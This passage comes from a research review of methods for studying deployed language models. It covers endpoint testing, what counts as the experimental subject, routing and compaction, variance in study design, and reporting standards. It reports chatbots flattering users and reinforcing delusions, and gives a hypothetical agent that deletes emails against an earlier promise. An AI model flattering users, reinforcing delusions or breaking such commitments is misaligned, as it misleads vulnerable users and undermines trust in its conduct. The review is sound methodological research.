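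*AEX* (2026) distinguishes tests on replies, which show what model an endpoint appears to serve, from attestation, which identifies the code that ran. In a trial with Llama 3 8B, secure hardware reduced total output by 15 percent with one request at a time but by only 3 percent with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy provider operates.

Attestation also has limits. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is harmless, so somebody still has to inspect the source and confirm that it produces the published hash. Attackers can sometimes extract secrets from secure hardware by physical means. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the evidence also depends on trust in the hardware manufacturer. The largest obstacle is that providers have to take part, whereas researchers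 can test replies without their help.

### Closed models

Researchers have no trusted weights to compare against for a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude, so the best available reference is the company's own endpoint, which is enough to check a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared unofficial "shadow" APIs with the official ones and found that one seller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini gave statistically different replies on two benchmarks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the same study found an endpoint sold as GPT-5 whose replies matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. A reseller that passes may still differ from the official endpoint on prompts the researcher didn't try.

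Comparing replies from a company's endpoint over time can't confirm that it serves the model the company names. If replies saved in March match new ones from June, the endpoint probably hasn't changed, but it may have been serving a different model all along. Methods that look for the nearest known model have the same weakness, because their profiles of closed models also come from replies the company supplied.

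On its own, a test on a closed model can show that the endpoint changed, and roughly when, but not what it serves. A new checkpoint, a quantized copy and an added system prompt could each produce the same test result. Attestation could help, since a company can publish a hash of its weights without revealing them.

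## What the experimental subject is

A statistical test can show that an endpoint changed between March and June, but researchers need to choose their subject before they can tell whether that change is an error or a result. A new checkpoint ends a study of one set of weights, but in a study of what ChatGPT tells people, it is another change to the product being studied.

### Six candidates

A researcher who writes that "Claude" or "ChatGPT" did something could mean at least six things.

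| Candidate | How to test it twice | What would be a different subject |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Run the same checkpoint again, with any prompts and settings | A checkpoint with further training |
| The weights with a fixed prompt and sampling settings | Keep the checkpoint, prompt and settings, and draw new replies | The same checkpoint with one more sentence in the system prompt |
| An endpoint over a stated period | Send the same requests to the same address within the period | The same address a month later, or another host |
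| An app as one class of users meets it | Recruit more users of the same kind | Users with another plan, country or age |
| The character that the model presents | Bring out the same character again, possibly with other weights | Another persona on the same weights |
| A single conversation | Copy it at some point and continue the copy | Any other conversation |

Whether the subject is the model or the app affects the measured result. Suppose one checkpoint flatters users in 25 percent of replies without a system prompt, 50 percent with a warm one and 10 percent with a blunt one. The weights have a separate rate of flattery for each prompt, not a single overall rate. If 80 percent of an app's users get the warm prompt and 20 percent get the blunt one, the app's rate is 42 percent. If users later split evenly between the two prompts, the app's rate falls to 30 percent, even though the weights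 haven't changed.

A study that names an endpoint also needs to say when it was tested, because findings from different dates can otherwise seem contradictory. Kirgis and colleagues found that `gpt-5-chat-latest` mostly reinforced delusions in August 2025 and mostly resisted them in October.

The choice of subject also determines the sample size. Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 conversations in each condition, which gives 14 subjects per condition if each conversation is a subject, but only one subject, measured 14 times, if the subject is a set of weights. With a thousand more conversations, they could describe that model more precisely but would still learn nothing about other models.

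Of the possible experimental subjects, a character is the hardest to identify again. Fraile Navarro's assistant stopped being Paul when the software dropped some text, although the weights stayed the same. Researchers also need a way to recognize the character that doesn't depend on the behavior they are studying. If they define a "friendly" character by its flattery, they can't report as a finding that the character flatters people.

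### One sentence, four claims

The sentence "ChatGPT encourages delusions" makes a different claim about each candidate.

| Subject | Restated claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | This checkpoint tends to reinforce delusional beliefs under many different system prompts | Tests of one confirmed checkpoint with many prompts, and no router or classifier that could replace its replies |
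| Endpoint | In the first half of August 2025, this endpoint reinforced delusions in a given share of test conversations | Repeated, dated conversations through the API with known settings |
| App | In October 2025, adults on the free plan who raised delusional ideas often got replies that reinforced them | Conversations from a representative sample of such users, with their usual memory and routing |
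| Character | ChatGPT reinforces delusions more as an "awakened" companion than as its usual assistant | An independent way to identify each persona, and tests of both on the same weights |

Kirgis and colleagues' data fit the endpoint version best. They only partly support the app version, because a simulated user wrote the messages. For ChatGPT-4o in the app, the data are inconclusive about the weights version, because a router may have sent some messages to another model.

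All four versions are about replies, but many readers will take "encourages delusions" to mean that people become more deluded. To show that, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs before and after they used ChatGPT and compare the changes with those in a similar group who did not use it.

### Weights, apps and the layers between

Some researchers treat the weights as the subject and the product layers as noise to remove. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* did this by keeping instructions and filters to a minimum. This approach makes sense because developers build many products on the same weights, so a tendency in the weights can reappear in all of them. It is also right for studying a trait that began in training, such as the stock denials of consciousness that Šekrst traced to training data.

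A researcher who treats the system prompt as noise can misjudge a product's harm, because the prompt's effect doesn't average out. Tests of Claude Fable 5's weights alone would have overstated the risk of bad replies about self-harm in Claude's app, where Anthropic had largely fixed the problem through the system prompt. Tests of Grok's weights alone would probably have understated the risk that Grok would bring up "white genocide" in unrelated replies, as it did in May 2025.

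Other researchers study the app because that is what people use. Wang and colleagues distinguish models from the "systems" that companies build around them. They ask about context validity, or whether a measurement from one setting holds in another. The app is the right subject for studies of harm to users.

The whole product is a poor subject for comparing two models. In tests of cyberattacks, Fable 5 was a safer product than Claude Opus 4.8, although its weights were better at such attacks. Someone who used the product result to decide which weights were safer to release without safeguards would have chosen the wrong ones. Results from an app also can't show which part of the product a trait came from, as with the Gemini app's pictures of German soldiers.

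In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) proposed auditing the company that makes a model, the model before its release, and the applications that developers build on it, with each audit informing the others. Neumann and Singh (2025) argue in *Caught in the Cascade* that audits of models and of finished applications both miss the layers between them.

Their example is an imaginary mental health chatbot. A user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed," and the memory layer adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights at work. Because of these messages, the therapy guidelines call for workplace counseling, and a safety filter then escalates the case as possible burnout. Auditing the model would show that it can recognize distress, and auditing the application would show what help it offered, but neither would show how a passing complaint became a high-priority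 case.

Testing the layers one at a time might not show it either. Suppose the chatbot escalates 2 percent of such messages with neither memory nor the filter, 4 percent with memory alone, 5 percent with the filter alone and 40 percent with both. Adding up the separate effects would predict only 7 percent. The interaction is

40 − 4 − 5 + 2 = 33 points

The effect of memory therefore also depends on which other components are present. Adding it to the bare model raises the rate by 2 points, while removing it from the full product lowers the rate by 35 points.

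In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) borrow the comparison that the parts of such a product are often more like ingredients in a soup than in a salad, so an auditor can't easily separate one from the rest. An audit of the application may show that something happened but not why. They add that different organizations control different parts, and each usually sees only its own. What counts as "the application" also depends on who is looking, since a content moderation service may be a whole application to an outside auditor but a single component to a developer who uses it.

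This argument explains well why a product can surprise everyone who worked on it. But both papers are mainly conceptual, and neither measures how large the interactions are in real products. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, personas moved larger models across a wider range of political positions than smaller ones. This casts doubt on Neumann and Singh's suggestion that larger models resist changes to their core behavior, which would limit what the other layers can do.

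Tracing the layers between the model and the user also can't answer some questions. It doesn't show which training data produced a trait, or how many users were harmed, which requires data on the people who use the app. It doesn't give a simple ranking of two models either, since one may flatter more than the other under one system prompt and less under another. Tracing the layers also takes a lot of work, because nine layers that can each be on or off have 512 combinations. Outsiders can switch very few of the layers.

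### What a user is talking to

Chatbot users often feel that they are talking to someone. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, users are talking to, and their answers imply different rules for when two replies come from the same subject. In an early piece, *You've never talked to a language model* (2023), Ben Schmidt called it a category error to think that a chatbot user is talking to an entity at all.

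Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a role without ever fully settling on one. They compare this to 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever choosing an object. Each answer rules out more objects. The chatbot keeps a set of possible characters open in the same way.

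If this is right, a personality questionnaire can mislead a researcher who asks all the questions in one conversation. The early answers limit the later ones, so the model could give consistent answers without having a stable trait. Its answers might be quite different if the researcher asked each question in a new conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, think the role-play view makes characters sound more fleeting than they are. They cite Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the models' activations. In Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles. The main one ran from typical assistants, such as teachers and librarians, to figures such as ghosts and demons. In another test, a conversation gradually led a model to claim that it was conscious, and its activations moved away from the assistant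 end. When the researchers kept the activations near that end, the claims stopped. This suggests that a character can have a measurable physical basis. The results are weaker evidence that characters have clear boundaries, and Beckmann and Butlin treat that claim as a hypothesis.

David Chalmers starts from the user's impression. Hundreds of people have emailed him about an AI, which he calls "Aura", that seemed to emerge over weeks or months of conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post, quotes his account of these emails and of "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if people can interpret its behavior as showing that belief, whether or not it has a mind, so even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has quasi-beliefs.

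Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a "thread", a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation's history from the one before. He rejects the abstract model because it doesn't change during a conversation, while what the user is talking to does. He also rejects the hardware, because one machine handles many conversations at once and successive messages in a conversation may go to different machines. A "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs in one conversation on whichever machines it uses, comes closer, but a product may switch models partway through the conversation.

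The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the companion who seems to last through a conversation is an illusion, because one reply may come from a data center in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia. Keeling and Street (2026) disagree in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They think the character exists in the conversation between the user and the model, so it can survive a change of model. Similarly, in the novel *The Princess Bride*, several people in turn take the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts, and the role continues as long as each one keeps up enough of the same behavior.

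Keeling and Street discuss Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, to answer the objection that users simply imagine these characters. Two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson thinks, whereas two users can predict whether a chatbot's character will refuse a request and then check who was right. This is good reason to think that a character can be a subject of experiments. It shows that the character has a mind only if successful prediction is enough for having one, a disputed view that Keeling and Street adopt without defending.

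The blog post on Chalmers raises a different problem. If a user tells a chatbot to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, the thread continues, but little of the earlier character remains. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a human parallel, the railroad worker Phineas Gage, whose personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain. Most people would say he was still the same person, but a researcher measuring his personality would have to treat the results from before and after the accident separately.

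### Routed and compacted conversations

Routing and compaction cause trouble for every account of the subject.

In a study of the weights, a conversation routed between two models contains replies from two subjects. If a second model writes reply 11 and the first writes reply 12, the first model reads reply 11 as if it were its own. Deleting reply 11 from the data doesn't remove its influence on later replies. Compaction doesn't change the weights, but afterward the transcript on the researcher's screen no longer matches the model's input.

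A study of the app can count routing and compaction as part of the product. But the company's rules for both are then part of the subject too, and the company can change them, as OpenAI did with its routing of conversations about distress. The layers are harder to separate in Neumann and Singh's approach, because an earlier reply can determine whether a router or a summary is involved.

On the role-play view, a second model given the same answers in the game of 20 questions may favor a different object. If a summary omits some answers, the objects they had ruled out become possible again, so the chatbot could contradict what it said earlier even though its weights had not changed.

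A thread, in Chalmers's sense, continues when a product routes a conversation between models. By the definition the blog post quotes, replies from GPT-5's fast and reasoning models form one thread, because each model receives the history from the other, although the post treats them as two. A thread therefore can't be the subject of a claim about either model's traits. Whether a thread continues after compaction depends on how strictly the definition is read. On a strict reading, every compaction starts a new thread, because a summary is not the conversation's history. On a looser reading, the thread continues even when the summary omits the user's main instruction, as 75 of 100 summaries did in the experiment with the email agent.

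Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread and conclude that a routed conversation contains two minds in succession, if it contains any. Their argument rests on the attention cache, the stored results of earlier calculations, which a new model can't use. For example, researchers asked Claude to rhyme with a line that ended "grab it" and found signs that it had planned "rabbit" before it began the next line. If a router switched models two words into that next line, the new model would receive those words but not the plan, and it might end the line with "habit".

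They also tested whether the cache affects a character. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to sound like Aura, then altered the cache for its earlier replies without changing the text. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a "language model" every time with the altered one. This is a small experiment on one model, but it shows that the visible text doesn't fully determine which character answers.

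When the same model moves to another machine, it can rebuild nearly the same cache from the same text, so Beckmann and Butlin allow that one instance may continue across the move. That reasoning doesn't extend to compaction, because the same weights then build a cache from a different text.

For Keeling and Street, a character survives routing if the new model keeps up enough of the character's behavior, which is a matter of degree. Compaction makes it unclear which conversation the character exists in, because the user sees the full history while the model receives a summary. Suppose the chatbot promised at turn 5 not to delete any emails, the summary left this out, and the chatbot deleted some at turn 60. A grader would record a broken promise after reading the full history, but not after reading only what the model received.

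## Designing and reporting a study

Researchers should write down their claim before they collect any replies, because the claim determines how to test it. Suppose a team wants to know whether Claude flatters small-business owners. "Claude's app praises weak business plans" is a claim about a product, so the team has to test it in the app, with settings that real owners use. "Opus 5.5 praises weak plans under many different system prompts" is a claim about one set of weights. An API suits it better, because the team can write the system prompts and see why each reply ended. If the team wants others to be able to repeat the test in ten years, it needs a model with downloadable weights.

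The claim also determines whether a reply from a fallback model counts as data or as a blocked request.

### Choosing the comparisons

To find out whether an API result holds in the app, the team can send the same plans through both at the same time. Small details of the app can distort this comparison. Wang and colleagues had their software type each prompt instead of pasting it, because one app turned long pasted prompts into file attachments. Researchers can also schedule data collection to avoid announced updates, though unannounced changes may still occur. Pu and colleagues collected their main set of replies between 1 and 22 April 2026, after the latest announced update to GPT-5.3 Instant and before OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

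This design measures a gap but doesn't show what causes it. To look for the cause, the team can test a bare API call, then test it with each layer added on its own, such as a system prompt, earlier messages, a user profile or web search. Layers can interact, so the team should also test all four together, then test them with each one removed in turn. That takes ten conditions, compared with 16 for every possible combination.

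Researchers should run all the conditions over the same days, in random order. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models questionnaires under two prompts, but used one prompt in April 2026 and the other in late June. The paper acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the deployed systems may also have changed in between.

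A team can run an open-weight model on its own hardware as a control for its methods. Suppose an AI judge rates 40 percent of Claude's replies as flattering in March and 50 percent in June. If the judge's figure for the local model also rises, from 30 to 38 percent, the judge or the team's software has probably changed, since the local weights have not. The team can find out which by scoring the March replies again with the June judge. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends that researchers record when and where they downloaded such a model, and store a copy if they can. The control can't show whether Claude's weights changed.

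The team can send a few fixed prompts every day to detect changes to an endpoint during the study. They can then use the statistical tests described earlier to help judge whether a difference in the responses is more than chance.

Studies of an app also need several accounts, because the user's plan, the country and the gradual release of new features can affect the replies. The team should spread each condition across the accounts and check that the app used the intended mode. Pu and colleagues selected ChatGPT's health mode for all 50 of their questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight questions all concerned someone else's health.

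### Calls, questions and days

More calls make a result more precise only up to a point. If a study averages scores over n items (here, business plans), with K runs of each item spread over D days, the variance of the average is roughly

Var(mean) ≈ σ²(item)/n + σ²(run)/(nK) + σ²(day)/D

The three σ terms are standard deviations that measure how much scores differ between items, between repeated runs of the same item, and between days. The square root of the whole sum is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the average score.

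Suppose the team scores each reply for flattery from 0 to 100, and the scores have a standard deviation of 30 points between plans, 20 between runs and 2 between days.

| Design | Total calls | Item part | Run part | Day part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 plans, 4 runs, 1 day | 1,600 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.55 |
| 400 plans, 40 runs, 1 day | 16,000 | 2.25 | 0.025 | 4 | 2.50 |
| 400 plans, 4 runs, 4 days | 1,600 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.87 |
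| 1,600 plans, 1 run, 4 days | 1,600 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.35 |

Making ten times as many calls on one day barely reduces the error, because day-to-day variation alone keeps it at 2 points or more, however many calls the team makes. Spreading the original 1,600 calls over four days cuts the error from that variation to 1 point at no extra cost. Using new plans instead of repeating the old ones reduces the error further, but the team then learns less about how consistent the replies are.

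The day of testing matters even more in comparisons. If the team tested the app on Monday and the API on Tuesday, differences between days alone would give the gap a standard error of √(4 + 4), or 2.8 points. Wang and colleagues found an average gap of only 3.4 points. Testing both on the same day removes any shared daily shift, and using the same plans for both removes much of the variation between items.

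The two-point figure is an assumption, and there is little evidence on how much results really vary from day to day. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) gave a model a physics task ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. It found no long-term drift, but scores followed patterns by weekday and hour. Single scores had a standard deviation of 26 points, so daily averages of 80 replies would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points through chance alone. Only variation beyond that is evidence that days differ. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran the same GPT-4.1 setup over five days and found fairly stable average results, although replies came faster at the weekend.

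To estimate the day variance for its own endpoint, a team can take the variance of the daily averages on its check prompts and subtract the variance expected from random differences between runs.

The formula also assumes that daily results vary randomly around a stable average, but an update can permanently change that average. After a reversal like the one Kirgis and colleagues found in `gpt-5-chat-latest`, an average over the periods before and after would describe neither period. Researchers should plot their results by date before averaging them.

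*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify their number of runs, for example by checking whether the average settles as they add more. This works for variation between runs, but if all the runs happen on one day, the average can settle on that day's value and still be wrong for the month.

### What to record

Many of the faults described earlier are invisible in the text of a reply, so the team needs to save more than the text.

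| Record | What it can reveal later |
|---|---|
| Model name requested and model name returned | An alias, a redirected name or a fallback |
| Date, time and time zone of each call | An update or outage during the study |
| Provider and exact endpoint | Differences between hosts |
| Full prompt, with system prompt and earlier messages | Missing or added text |
| All settings, including those left at their defaults | A changed default |
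| Stop reason and any error | A classifier's block or a length limit |
| Fallback fields, and a fingerprint if the API returns one | A second model, or changed serving software |
| Account plan, country, memory and personality settings | Differences between app users |
| The raw reply, before any cleaning | Mistakes in the team's own scoring |

A fingerprint here is a code meant to change when the company changes the system behind the endpoint. An app returns few of these fields, so the best substitute is to save the whole page, including any label that names the model.

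Researchers should record all this during the study, because they may not be able to reconstruct it later. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) tested four models on questions about dementia care in April 2026. The paper lists a dated snapshot for GPT-5 but says that this name documents the project's configuration and may not be the version that answered in April. For Mistral Large, it lists an alias, `mistral-large-latest`. Saving the returned model name with each reply would have given the researchers better evidence of which version answered.

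Researchers should also record blocked and refused items. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 27 papers from eight leading journals that used language models to measure social concepts. In one, the researchers discarded the data that had triggered a content filter. In another, they repeated their request until the model gave a number. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are offensive and a filter blocks 50 of those. Dropping the blocked posts lowers the measured share of offensive posts from 20 percent to 150 out of 950, or 15.8 percent. One paper in the sample showed that removing refusals left its results unchanged, but readers can check this only if researchers report what they removed.

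### What the guidelines ask for

Several fields now have reporting checklists. The broadest for psychology and social science is GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). A panel of 68 experts rated possible items, and a larger panel of 80 then voted on a revised list. Fourteen items received the required majority of more than two-thirds. Some panel members also wrote the paper, so the vote is weaker evidence of agreement across the field than it may appear.

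GUIDE-LLM asks researchers to report the exact model version, the date and the access route, and warns against labels such as "ChatGPT". It also covers settings (including quantization and reasoning effort), memory, exact prompts, system instructions, and how unusable replies were handled. Reporting these details would prevent many of the confusions in earlier studies. But the checklist doesn't ask for the returned model name, the stop reason or the user's subscription plan, and conversation transcripts are optional. A researcher could complete it without noticing that a second model had written some of the replies.

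TRIPOD-LLM, a medical checklist, has items for reporting the model's name, its version and the last date of training or use. It also has an item on settings such as temperature and seed, but that item doesn't apply to every type of study. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which tested a system in a primary care clinic, marked it "Not Required". Another medical checklist, CHART, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* followed CHART's recommendations and recorded model identifiers, access routes and testing dates during the study.

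### How often papers comply

In a survey of 89 researchers for *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), 82 percent considered it essential to report the exact model version, and 69 percent the full prompt. Published papers often omit these details.

The table combines four reviews. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) covers radiology, *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* covers health advice, and *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers cancer care. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) examined papers from ICSE, a major software engineering conference.

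| Field | Papers | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 246 | Exact version 28%, date of access 36%, full prompts 41% |
| Health advice from chatbots | 137 | Date 39%, location 4%, full replies 47% |
| Chatbots for cancer patients and caregivers | 8 | Full prompts in none, system prompt in one |
| Software engineering (ICSE) | 177 | Settings for generating text 50% |

Reporting seems to be improving in software engineering, where the share of ICSE papers that reported such settings rose from 31 percent in 2023 to 58 percent in 2025. In radiology, the share of papers with full prompts fell from 52 to 30 percent after the TRIPOD-LLM checklist appeared in July 2024, and no other item on models or prompts improved significantly. But Suh and colleagues' sample ended that December, so researchers had probably finished many of the later papers before they could have read the checklist.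 It is too early to conclude from this that checklists don't work.

Poor reporting can make a study hard to reproduce. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) examined 69 software engineering studies and found only five fit to repeat. It partly reproduced two of them and could not reproduce the other three. Missing files, unspecified software versions and retired models caused some of the problems.

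Even with a complete report, others can't rerun a study once its model has been retired. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. For about 42 percent of these, the company had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after its retirement. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require exact version names. For work that others must be able to repeat, such as support for clinical guidelines, they recommend open-weight models, with the weights archived alongside the paper.

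### Obstacles to testing apps

An app study can be slow and hard to run legally. Wang and colleagues warn that companies' terms may restrict browser automation even for research, which could prevent other researchers from repeating their study. They released their software with advice to follow the applicable terms and limit the rate of requests.

Researchers can collect app replies by hand instead of automating the process, but this limits the size of a study. Wang and colleagues' design required 7,290 app replies for each system, which would take one person about 120 hours at one minute per prompt. This helps explain why Kirgis and colleagues, who tested the app by hand, ran so few conversations. Researchers can also ask volunteers to submit prompts from their own accounts. This includes real memory and settings, but gives researchers less control and raises privacy concerns.

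### What companies could offer

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* suggests that companies make APIs more stable by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available long enough for most comparisons, and giving users reason to trust that they are doing both.

Other proposals would make the apps easier to study. Kirgis and colleagues want endpoints that match the chat app as closely as possible, and point out that researchers cannot test at scale how ChatGPT routes sensitive conversations. Pu and colleagues go further and want regulators to require companies with consumer health products to give researchers an API that reproduces what patients encounter.

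Companies have reasons to withhold some of this. Anthropic said it hid limits on Claude Fable 5 because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses. The same concern applies to classifier thresholds and safety router rules. Companies probably have commercial reasons too. Detailed instructions and routing rules could help a competitor copy a product, other firms could resell an endpoint that behaved like the app, and keeping old snapshots running takes up processors that newer models could use.

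Security and commercial concerns are much stronger reasons to withhold a classifier's threshold than to withhold the date it changed. A company could attach a code to every reply, in the app and the API, that changes whenever it updates the checkpoint, system prompt, router or classifiers. Researchers would then know when to stop combining their data, and attackers would learn little about how the safeguards work. xAI and Anthropic already publish many of their system prompts, which weakens the commercial argument for hiding them.

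An endpoint that reproduces the app would be more useful than a code, but researchers would still have to check it against the app. OpenAI presented `chatgpt-4o-latest` as a way to test the model in ChatGPT, but in Kirgis and colleagues' study it behaved very differently from the app. Wang and colleagues cite a similar concern from research on social media, where the data platforms give researchers may not match what users see. A team with such an endpoint could run most of its study there and check the results by sending a random sample of the same prompts through the app on the same days.
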